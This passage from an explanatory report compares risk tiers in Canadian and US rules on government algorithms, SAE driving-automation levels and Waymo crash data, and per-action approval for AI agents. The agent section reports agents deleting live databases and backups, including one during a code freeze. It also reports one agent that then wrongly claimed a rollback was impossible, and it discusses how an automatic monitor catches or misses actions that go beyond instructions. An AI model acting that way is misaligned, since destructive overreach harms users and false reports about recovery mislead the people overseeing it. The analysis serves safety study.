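An officer can reopen a claim and pay the difference, so "reversible" is a reasonable answer if somebody notices the mistake. The department recalculates a claim if the claimant asks, but the rules at the time required no notice for a Level I system, so a former claimant who was owed $300 would have had little reason to ask. The main protection is therefore officers' random spot checks of claims with no expected change.

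The form also contains two answers that are hard to reconcile. The department received four risk points because the model connects to other IT systems, then a mitigation point for using the information in a closed system with no connections to any other system. Changing either answer would have had little effect on the level, but an outside reviewer, which Level I doesn't require, would probably have asked about them.

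### The dispute over work-permit tools

IRCC gives better reasons for its answers. Applicants have 90 days to reapply after a refusal and can ask the Federal Court to review it. The department approves many people it previously refused, so most refusals have no permanent effect. The tools only approve eligibility, so the department believes they have no negative impacts.

This last point explains how the department could rate the stakes as very high but the economic impact as little or none. A work permit matters a great deal to the applicant, but the department assessed only the impact of the tools, not that of the officer's decision that follows. The questionnaire asks about "the decision", which can be read either way.

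All seven immigration assessments that the department had listed in 2023 put their systems in Level II. The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* lists newer ones, including an August 2025 assessment of facial recognition for passports and a November 2025 assessment of a tool for study permit extensions. The portal's search results don't show their levels, so comparing them requires opening each file.

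In *Drawing the Line*, immigration lawyer Mario Bellissimo (2026) writes that Canada's immigration department presents its automated tools as operational support that needs less transparency and legislative scrutiny, because an officer makes the final decision. Bellissimo argues that this description no longer captures what automation does. The article responds to the department's first AI strategy, which includes its own framework for categorising uses of AI, according to *Canada’s immigration department has published its first-ever AI strategy* (Moosapeta and Shank, 2026).

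IRCC is right that automating only approvals removes the most obvious harm. Its *Automation tools to improve processing for work permit extensions and PGWPs* confirms that applicants can still get a permit if a tool doesn't approve them. But the tools determine who gets a quick answer and who waits for a full review. Immigration News Canada puts the average wait for a study permit extension at 162 days.

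The officers who process work permits also see how the tools sorted each application. The department trains them not to let this influence their decisions, as a precaution against automation bias. Its quality checks test whether officers would have approved the same applicants that the tools approved. Those checks can detect wrong approvals, but not whether officers are too suspicious of applicants the tools didn't approve. The department could test for this by having officers decide some applications without seeing how the tools sorted them, then comparing the refusal rates.

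Newer questions address this problem more directly. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) includes questions about how serious it would be if the system wrongly included or overlooked someone, and whether people could suffer because the department doesn't use the system on their case. But it no longer includes the question about very high stakes, which gave the work-permit tools four points.

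Level II involves outside review. Data scientists from Canada's foreign ministry reviewed the immigration department's (IRCC's) work on a similar tool. Their task included validating the impact assessment, according to IRCC's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model*.

### How much reversibility counts

The questionnaire offers four answers on reversibility: reversible, likely reversible, difficult to reverse and irreversible. In both assessments, "reversible" scored one point. The secretariat's text of the questions doesn't list the points for the other answers. On duration, the mildest answer scored one point and the next scored two. If the points on reversibility also rise by one with each answer, "irreversible" is worth four.

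On the current form, four points would be 2.4% of the maximum of 169. Changing the answer from "reversible" to "irreversible" would add three points, or 1.8%. On the older form, a connection to another IT system added four points by itself.

The two assessments can't be measured against 169, because they used an older version with different questions. That version's maximum must have been at least about 120 points, since 30 points was at most 25% of it, and below 208, since 52 points was more than 25%. An answer of "irreversible" would have raised the work-permit tools to 55 points, or to 59 if the answer were worth eight points. Both scores are less than half of 120, so the tools would have stayed in Level II.

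The directive describes Level IV impacts as irreversible and perpetual, but a system with exactly those answers may still score at Level I or II. The answer on irreversibility hardly affects the level unless many other answers also indicate high risk. An extra rule could make the scores match the descriptions, for example by placing any system with very high and irreversible impacts at Level III or higher, whatever its total score.

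### The US definition of high-impact AI

The US government has only two tiers. The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, is a memorandum from the White House office that oversees federal agencies. It replaced a memorandum from the Biden administration. AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of the following:

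- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, jobs and other programmes
- access to critical government services
- health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, such as classified information

One serious effect is enough to make a use high-impact, and well-organized data cannot offset it. A use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision.

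The memorandum lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. They include diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, assessing the risk posed by immigrants, screening applicants for federal jobs, deciding who gets public housing or other critical benefits, and detecting benefit fraud. An official who concludes that a listed use isn't high-impact must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who can overrule the decision at any time. The agency must also publish a summary of its reasons.

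But the presumption applies only to AI that is a principal basis for a decision, and the memorandum doesn't define that phrase. The same software could be in either tier depending on the workload of the officer who uses it. The program's score is probably not a principal basis if the officer also reads a 40-page file and treats the score as one fact among many. It almost certainly is if the officer has two minutes per case and nearly always follows the score.

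Rule-based programs are a larger gap in the memorandum. It doesn't count a system whose behaviour is "defined only by human-defined rules" as AI, so the Canadian work-permit tools would be exempt from its requirements. The employment insurance model would count as AI because it was trained on data. It might also be high-impact, because no officer makes a separate decision when the department closes a claim on the model's prediction.

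### Minimum practices, waivers and pilots

Agencies have to do seven things for each high-impact use:

1. test the system before using it
2. assess its impact, including the costs and the effects of not using it
3. monitor how it performs
4. train the people who operate it
5. provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a way to fail safely
6. offer affected people a timely human review and an appeal, when appropriate
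7. let users and the public give feedback

The impact assessment needs a reviewer who wasn't involved in developing the system, but the reviewer can be an agency employee. A named person must sign to accept the risk. As in Canada and the EU, nobody sets a maximum error rate. The agency must plan to stop using a system that doesn't perform "at an appropriate level", but the agency decides what level is appropriate.

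The chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to the Office of Management and Budget within 30 days, renew it every year and publish a summary.

Pilots are exempt from the seven practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them, but agencies must still apply the practices where practicable and let people opt in and out where possible. The exemption makes it easier to gather evidence before a full launch, although Utah's prescription pilots gather it with the strictest checks at the start. The memorandum doesn't define "limited" numerically. An agency with 5 million clients might call a six-month trial with 5,000 of them limited, and a 2% rate of wrongful refusals would still affect 100 people.

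### What agencies did at the deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the practices in place or stop using the AI in question. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and looked at their public inventories of AI uses.

| Agency | What it did or reported |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
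| Labor | Reported full compliance; listed one high-impact use |
| NASA | Reported proper safeguards for its one high-impact use, but hadn't finished the independent review |
| State | Retired one high-impact use; gave no information on appeals for its other two |
| Energy | Reclassified two systems as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one system; hadn't met all the requirements for another |
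| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Transportation, Commerce | Posted no updated inventory and didn't respond |

Veterans Affairs' four withdrawals suggest that a deadline with consequences can work. The department uses AI to help review colonoscopies and breast exams. But the inventories show only what agencies wrote about their safeguards, and a completed "testing" field doesn't show how many tumours a system missed.

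The reclassifications are harder to interpret. The Department of Energy relabeled Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365 at one of its laboratories, and the Environmental Protection Agency relabeled a records management system. These are general office tools that plausibly aren't a principal basis for any serious decision, so the original labels may have been mistakes. But the new labels also exempted the systems from the requirements just as those requirements came due. The Department of Energy didn't answer questions about the change.

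FedScoop found hardly any waivers. The Department of Energy had one, which waived the independent review of a Los Alamos tool that searches documents for lessons from past work. The review wasn't mandatory anyway, because the department had classified the tool as not high-impact. An agency that can change a tool's classification has little need for waivers, which it must report and renew.

The missing inventories may matter most. Homeland Security agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and identify them by matching their faces against a database. A wrong match could lead agents to detain the wrong person. The department had been through a partial government shutdown of more than 50 days, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that this did not excuse missing the deadline, since everybody knew it was coming. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy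 & Technology added that agencies had been working on similar practices since March 2024.

### A score or a definition

A definition is easier to manipulate than a score. An official can remove all seven requirements at once by writing that a program's output isn't a principal basis for decisions. To lower a score enough, a department usually has to slant several answers. A Canadian system with 90 points must lose six to drop from Level III to Level II, which might take two or three slanted answers about impact and data. Near a cut-off, though, one answer can be enough, and the department can see how many points it needs to lose.

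The score is also easier for outsiders to check because anyone can add up the published points, read the reasons and compare the answers. That comparison reveals the two conflicting answers about the employment insurance model. A US inventory that changes a label from "high-impact" to "not high-impact" gives readers much less to check unless the agency also publishes a good explanation.

However, the points can be added correctly even if the answers are wrong. Readers can see that a department chose "moderate impact", but two honest assessors could disagree about what that means. An agency can at least test whether an output is the "principal basis" for decisions by checking how often officers' decisions change when the output does, though this takes more effort than adding up points.

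A definition also handles extreme cases better than a score. In the US, a program that decides who gets public housing is presumed high-impact if its output is a principal basis for the decision. In Canada, the same program could score up to 84 points and still refuse families without an officer making the decision.

Neither country does much to catch systems that agencies have rated too low. Canadian departments need outside experts only from Level II, so nobody has to review an assessment that wrongly produced Level I. In the US, independent review is required only for high-impact AI, so an agency that wrongly labels a system "not high-impact" also avoids the review. Chief AI officers can overrule such labels, but they work for the same agency and are responsible for promoting AI there.

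An outside auditor could instead re-examine a random sample of low-tier systems every year. If an agency had 200 of them and 10% were in the wrong tier, a sample of 20 would have almost a 90% chance of including at least one of the misplaced systems.

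## Levels of automation in driving

Carmakers and lawmakers use six levels to describe how much of the driving a car can do itself. The levels come from J3016, a standard published by the engineering association SAE International. They depend only on how a person and a machine divide the work of driving, whereas Canadian and US government rules sort systems mainly by the harm they could do.

### Who does what at each level

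SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) separates steering and speed control from watching the road and reacting to what happens there. A third task, the fallback, is taking over when the system fails or reaches its limits.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
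| 1: Driver assistance | Shared: the system does one of the two | Driver | Driver |
| 2: Partial automation | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3: Conditional automation | System | System | A person, when the system asks |
| 4: High automation | System | System | System |
| 5: Full automation | System | System | System |

Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, is Level 1. At Level 3, the driver can stop watching the road but must be ready to take over. At Level 4, the driver can sleep, because the system can bring the car to a "minimal risk condition" by itself, for example by stopping on the hard shoulder.

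Levels 1 to 4 work only within an operational design domain, the conditions the maker designed the feature for. These may include road type, speed, weather, time of day and area. A robotaxi that covers one city is therefore Level 4, however well it drives there. A Level 5 system would have to drive wherever a typical driver could.

The levels apply to features, so one car may have a Level 2 feature for motorways and a Level 4 feature that parks it.

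### What a level leaves out

An airport shuttle on an enclosed track and a robotaxi in city traffic are both Level 4, although the shuttle has little chance of hitting anyone. A higher level doesn't mean a safer or more dangerous car. SAE International calls the levels "nominal, rather than ordinal" and points out that a Level 3 feature for open roads in bad weather needs much better technology than such a shuttle.

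Unlike the safety integrity levels for industrial equipment, the driving levels don't include a required reliability. The maker assigns the level according to what it intends the feature to do. A robotaxi designed to drive without human help would still be Level 4 if it crashed every 1,000 miles. A prototype with a test driver at the wheel also counts as Level 4 if the finished product is meant to drive without one.

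Two systems at the same level can therefore differ a lot in safety. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared the early crash rates of two Level 4 systems in San Francisco and found that driverless cars from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, crashed more often per mile than those from Waymo, Google's sister company. The comparison used only about a million driverless miles for Waymo and three-quarters of a million for Cruise.

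A regulator setting a deployment threshold has to specify the operational design domain and an acceptable crash rate as well as the level of automation. Speed alone makes a big difference, since a car has nine times as much kinetic energy at 60 mph as at 20 mph.

### Why reliability has to come first

A driving error may leave little time for correction, because a car at 30 mph covers 44 feet in a second, and neither an appeal nor compensation can undo a death. By contrast, when a benefits office wrongly stops a payment, the family has some weeks to object before it loses its flat.

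The ability to contest a decision is of little use as a safeguard in driving, and nobody on board a driverless car can correct the system. So most of the assurance that the car is safe has to come from evidence gathered before it carries passengers, and from its fallback if something goes wrong.

The fallback can also cause harm. On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against the signal, threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi and fled. The robotaxi also hit her. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) explains that the vehicle did not detect that she was underneath and tried to reach a minimal risk condition. It dragged her 20 feet and stopped with a rear wheel on her legs. She survived with severe injuries.

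*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) traces the accident to several gaps in the software. The software didn't recognise that a car in the next lane was about to hit a pedestrian, and then it lost track of her. When the robotaxi started to pull over, the software didn't account for the car having just run over what was presumably a person. The robotaxi could have avoided the dragging by waiting for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to move.

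Pulling over is usually sensible, because a car stopped in its lane blocks traffic and another car may run into it. But pulling over is also a driving decision, and its error rate after a collision may be much higher than in normal driving. Suppose that once every million miles, a robotaxi has a collision that makes it pull over. After 10 million miles, its maker has ten cases, and even if all ten went well, the failure rate could be as high as 26%. Makers therefore have to test pulling over separately, in staged accidents and in simulation.

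Stopping immediately isn't always right, for example on a railway crossing. A narrower rule would have covered this case by requiring a car that may have hit a person to stay where it is until someone has checked. Such a rule also needs remote staff to pass on what they know. Cruise's remote assistants seem to have known about the dragging almost at once, but its crisis team didn't learn of it until early the next morning. The company then failed to volunteer the dragging to regulators, took its cars off the road and cut 24% of its workforce.

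### The 275 million miles

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a US research institute, calculated in *Driving to Safety* how long it would take to prove that driverless cars are safe. US drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

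When fleets were tiny, the figure was a strong argument against relying on road tests. It is now mostly of historical interest, since Waymo's *Safety Impact* page reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. But fatal crashes are still too rare for that distance to show much about their rate. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US rate at 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles since 2014. If a fleet had driven Waymo's distance without any fatal crashes, the upper bound on its rate would still be 1.1 per 100 million miles, the low end of the US range.

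Researchers therefore compare more common outcomes, such as crashes in which anyone is hurt.

### Waymo's crash record

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, is the latest peer-reviewed comparison on Waymo's list. It covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 and compares Waymo's crashes with police-reported crashes of human drivers, matched for vehicle type, road type and location.

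Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes with injuries, with serious injuries and with airbag deployments. Of 11 crash types, the reduction was largest for collisions between vehicles at intersections, and those with injuries were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly less frequent, and no crash type was significantly more frequent.

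Waymo has since updated the figures by the same methods. These run to June 2026:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

In the top row, Waymo had about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Its weakest result is for rear-end crashes, with 88 injury crashes against an expected 169. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so these include cases where another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind.

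*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that an earlier study of 7.1 million miles found 80% fewer injury crashes. The estimate has hardly changed while the mileage has grown nearly fortyfold, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

The human benchmark is less reliable. Waymo has to report even minor crashes, but about 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported to the police, so the researchers raised the human rate to compensate. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, rather than 82%. They couldn't adjust for the time of day, although late-night driving is riskier. The comparison also excludes freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow.

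The human drivers in the comparison include drunk drivers and people in old cars. Insurance claims allow a stricter comparison. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an analysis of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than drivers of the latest cars with modern safety features. Waymo took part in that analysis too, but anyone can check Waymo's crash counts against the reports it files with the US regulator.

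All this is good evidence that Waymo's system is much safer than the average driver on the streets where it operates. It doesn't apply to another company's Level 4 system, and it is weaker evidence of how safe Waymo's cars are on a snowy freeway.

### Level 2 and the inattentive driver

In a driverless taxi, the system is clearly driving. At Level 2, the system steers, brakes and accelerates, while a human driver watches for its mistakes and is usually held responsible for them. Like officers who monitor a program, drivers find it hard to stay alert, and they have less reason to try when the system works well.

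Suppose a system makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and the driver misses one in 1,000 of them. The car crashes once every million miles. An update then reduces mistakes to one every 10,000 miles, but the driver starts reading messages and misses one in 50. The car now crashes every 500,000 miles, twice as often as before.

The best-known case is Tesla's Autopilot. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, reviewed 956 crashes before closing its investigation in April 2024. In about half, the agency lacked data, another driver was to blame, or Autopilot wasn't in use. In 211 of the other 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least hit less hard. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers engaged and let them use it too freely, and that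 drivers expected it to do more than it could.

Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in December 2023 to add stronger warnings through a software update. Crashes continued, so NHTSA opened a second investigation into whether the update was enough. NHTSA's crash counts are strong evidence that many drivers weren't supervising the car as Level 2 requires. They don't establish how dangerous Autopilot is per mile, or whether the same drivers would have crashed less without it.

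*Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China* similarly found that distraction played a part in 28.7% of crashes involving cars with low-level automation and 9.8% of other crashes. Reporters may look harder for a distracted driver when a car was partly driving itself, so the true gap could be smaller.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for one such crash. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Florida in 2019 when he bent down to pick up a phone. The car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla had to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

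The trial court let the award stand, and Tesla appealed. 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a brief that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed in July 2026. They want the appeals court to overturn the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, or about $129 million. They argue that huge awards discourage useful innovation. Cutting the damages would not change the jury's division of blame.

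Under J3016, a driver who neglects the road still has the role of driver. That is reasonable for a set of definitions, but a deployment threshold that relied on it would assume supervision that may not be happening. Makers design Level 3 and 4 features to refuse to work outside their operational design domain, but a Level 2 feature needn't have such a block. A regulator could require Level 2 features to have one, along with a camera that checks where the driver is looking, and could judge the system by how often ordinary drivers crash while using it.

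### Safer than which driver

"Better than the average driver" is the easiest threshold to measure, because police and insurers already collect the data, but it is quite lax. Suppose impaired or distracted people drive 5% of all miles and crash ten times as often per mile as the careful drivers who drive the rest. The average crash rate is then 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45 times that of a careful driver. A system that crashed 20% less often than average would still crash 16% more often than a careful driver, and would have to crash 31% less often than average to match one.

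The UK chose the stricter comparison. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for roads to be safer overall. Nobody records how many miles careful drivers cover, so nobody can calculate their crash rate directly. Waymo gets around this partly by comparing how well its system avoids collisions with how well a model of a sober driver who is watching the danger does.

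A careful driver is also a useful standard for judging single decisions. A fleet that had 50% fewer crashes than human drivers but sometimes drove on with a pedestrian under the car would pass a test based on averages, even though no careful driver would knowingly do that.

The newest rules apply the same idea. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. The rules require vehicles to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Makers also have to monitor their cars on the road and record safety data. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), written shortly before the vote, describes two versions of the rules. One binds the countries that apply it, including EU members and Japan, and the other is a template for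 countries such as the US and China. Both start at Level 3, so they don't cover Autopilot or other Level 2 systems.

The binding version isn't in force yet. It takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the member countries object, under a notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July.

Neither version sets a maximum crash rate. The maker has to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. An authority or assessor then reviews it. Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, leaves makers to explain how they apply the careful driver standard, without recommending a particular method. If one maker used crash statistics and another a simulated driver, their results would be hard to compare. The accuracy thresholds that providers set for themselves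 under the EU's AI Act have the same weakness.

This flexibility may also keep the rules out of US law. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says that federal vehicle standards must be specific and objective, and that the US almost certainly won't copy the UN text into its regulations.

### Whether to deploy early

A strict threshold can lead to more deaths if human drivers keep killing people until it is met. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared allowing driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They modelled hundreds of possible futures. Over 30 years, waiting didn't save more lives in any of them, and in some it led to over half a million more deaths. The early cars prevent some deaths from the start, and experience on the road helps their makers improve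 them sooner.

The argument for early deployment depends on it not delaying better cars. Suppose 40,000 people a year die on the roads and driverless cars would cover a tenth of all miles. Cars that are 10% safer would save 400 lives a year, or 4,000 over the ten years it takes to develop cars that are 90% safer, which would save 3,600 a year. If an early disaster led governments to ban the technology and the better cars arrived 14 months late, the whole gain would be lost. If road experience instead brought the better cars forward by a year, it would save another 3,200 lives.

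Cruise's accident is some evidence for the danger of a backlash, but it mainly hurt Cruise. Waymo went on expanding in the same city.

An average can also improve while some people become less safe. If 80 of every 100 road deaths were people in cars and 20 were pedestrians, a system that cut deaths in cars to 60 but raised pedestrian deaths to 30 would reduce total deaths by 10%. But more pedestrians would die, and they never chose to ride in it. A regulator can prevent this by setting a separate limit for pedestrians. Waymo would meet it easily, with 93% fewer pedestrian injury crashes.

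In practice, it is hard to show that a car is 10% safer. Human drivers have 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles, and a fleet that was 10% safer would need to drive about 20 billion miles for an even chance of proving, with 95% confidence, that it was safer at all. Injury crashes are more common, at 3.77 per million miles for human drivers in Waymo's cities, so the same test using those would take about 65 million miles. If the car had half as many injury crashes as people do, about 3 million miles would be enough, which 500 taxis each driving 50,000 miles a year would cover in under two months. A regulator can therefore start with a small fleet in a limited area and let it grow as the injury figures come in. The drawback is that a car only slightly safer than people will stay in a small fleet for years, when a larger one might have saved a few more lives.

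## AI agents and approval of single actions

Unlike a driving system, which does one kind of work, an AI agent may do dozens. An agent is a model that carries out tasks using tools, for example to edit files, send email or make payments. In the benefits office, the same agent might read a claimant's file, which harms nobody, and a minute later delete the claims database, which the office may never recover.

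A single tier for that agent would have to suit either its worst action or its usual ones. Suppose it takes 200 actions in a morning, and two of them could do lasting damage. Under a high tier, an officer would have to answer 200 approval requests to check those two, while under a low tier the agent would work alone and nobody would check them. The office can avoid this by setting a separate threshold for each kind of action.

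### Sorting actions by their effects

A simple scheme lets some actions run freely, requires confirmation for others and bars the rest. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an "auto mode" that works similarly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent can read files without any check. It can also edit files inside the user's project, because version control records the changes. A second AI model, rather than the user, checks most other actions and blocks those that look dangerous or go beyond what the user authorised.

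Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five classes of action, from R0 for only reading data to R4 for actions such as sending content to outsiders. In R1, the user can restore the earlier state exactly. This requires a full copy of that state and the ability to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. In R2, the restored state may differ in small ways that the user accepts. By default, their software asks for approval for actions in R2 and above, and treats any action it doesn't recognise as R4.

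People can disagree about a tool's class. Sufi reviewed 148 tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, and matched the original class for only 75 while choosing a higher class for 67 others. Some differences came from assumptions about whether outsiders might see a change. The class can also depend on the command, since one database tool may both look up a record and erase it.

Waghmare and Sufi warn that reversibility can't replace severity. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades 12 classes of action by both. It treats a draft memo as fully reversible, a trade within a cancellation window as partly reversible and a wire transfer as irreversible. The last of the 12 classes covers agents that create other agents, because doing so can multiply the effects of a mistake.

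### Booking a trip

Suppose someone asks an agent to book a three-day business trip for under €900. The approvals could fall as follows:

| Step | If the agent gets it wrong | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Read the calendar and compare flights | The user loses a few minutes | Run freely |
| Draft an itinerary | The user edits or deletes it | Run freely |
| Reserve a hotel with free cancellation | The user cancels before the deadline | Run freely, with a reminder |
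| Buy a non-refundable €400 ticket and give the airline a passport number | The money is gone and the airline has the number | Confirm |
| Email the dates to a client | The client may already have made plans | Confirm |
| Raise the spending limit on the card | Later mistakes can cost far more | Bar |

The referral rule explains the difference between the hotel and the flight. Suppose a confirmation takes half a minute of the user's time, worth €0.25, and the user reliably spots mistakes. Asking about the €400 ticket is worthwhile if the agent makes a mistake more than once in 1,600 purchases. If cancelling a wrong hotel reservation costs €1 of the user's time, asking is worthwhile only if more than a quarter of reservations are wrong.

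A hotel reservation is easy to reverse only until free cancellation ends, so the agent should ask the user for approval again before then. The rules also need to limit the total amount an agent can commit, because an agent that reserves four hotels and fails to cancel three could cost the user hundreds of euros, even if each reservation was permitted.

### How often people are involved

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by a model) from software that customers had built on Claude. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

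Claude assigned these labels from the context of each call. Anthropic checked labels manually and found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so 73% is an upper bound. Claude also couldn't tell whether an action was real or part of a test. Because the sample consists of calls rather than tasks, long programming jobs with many small edits get extra weight.

Even when only 0.8% of calls are irreversible, many tasks can include one. If each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a task of 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one irreversible call.

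Humans were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. In Claude Code, new users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users switch from approving actions to monitoring, and argues that regulators shouldn't require approval of every action. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but other evidence also suggests that such a requirement would achieve little.

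### Whether people read approval requests

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier figure was 93%. A high approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, so Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous would run if a tester approved it.

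The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the automatic check stopped 89%. The testers stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. None of their own files were at risk in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than usual. Still, the drop within sessions is consistent with people no longer reading the requests.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the 89% applies to commands chosen for the test. In an earlier evaluation, the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The check also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team users in August 2026, but still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

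Smaller studies also found that people often skip the requests. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 users said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" to make them go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file damage by agents and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. These reports can't show how often approval works, because people don't report damage that a careful user prevented.

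Better approval requests help to some extent. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems fine to anyone who hasn't followed the earlier steps.

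Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions about an agent's requests. Volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe requests when they saw a short description of the next action, 32.5% when they saw the user's original instructions and a full log, and 24.2% when they saw a summary of the combined consequences. The difference between the log and the summary could be due to chance. Volunteers took 33 seconds with the summary, compared with 16 with the short description, and approved slightly fewer harmless requests. Half of all the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers had more reason to be suspicious than someone at work, who might see one unsafe request in a thousand.

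### Three deletions

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a programming agent from the software company Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did so during a "code freeze", which was supposed to prevent changes to live systems but evidently hadn't removed the agent's ability to make them.

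The agent then reported that a rollback wouldn't work, but Lemkin tried one and recovered the data. A user who had believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data. Users therefore need to learn about recovery options from the storage system, since an agent that has made a mistake may also be wrong about whether it can be undone. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, improving its rollback tools and starting work on a mode in which the agent can only plan.

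A similar accident happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. A coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's live database and backups in nine seconds, causing a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary. Nine seconds is too short for a person monitoring an agent to step in.

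Railway hosted the database. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains that people who deleted data through the company's website had 48 hours to change their minds, but software that sent the same instruction directly deleted the data at once. Railway recovered the data, apparently in full according to Tom's Hardware, and now applies the 48-hour delay to both routes and to backups.

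In October 2026, an agent reportedly deleted the finished edit of a Swedish television series weeks before its release. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that the backup system had failed, so the editors had to cut the whole season again from the raw footage. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor" and not AI. Either way, an organisation that relies on backups to make deletion reversible should first test whether it can restore them.

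### Autonomy levels for agents

Some proposals grade the whole agent by how independently it works. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role:

| Level | User's role | What this means for booking a trip |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans the trip and asks for help with single steps |
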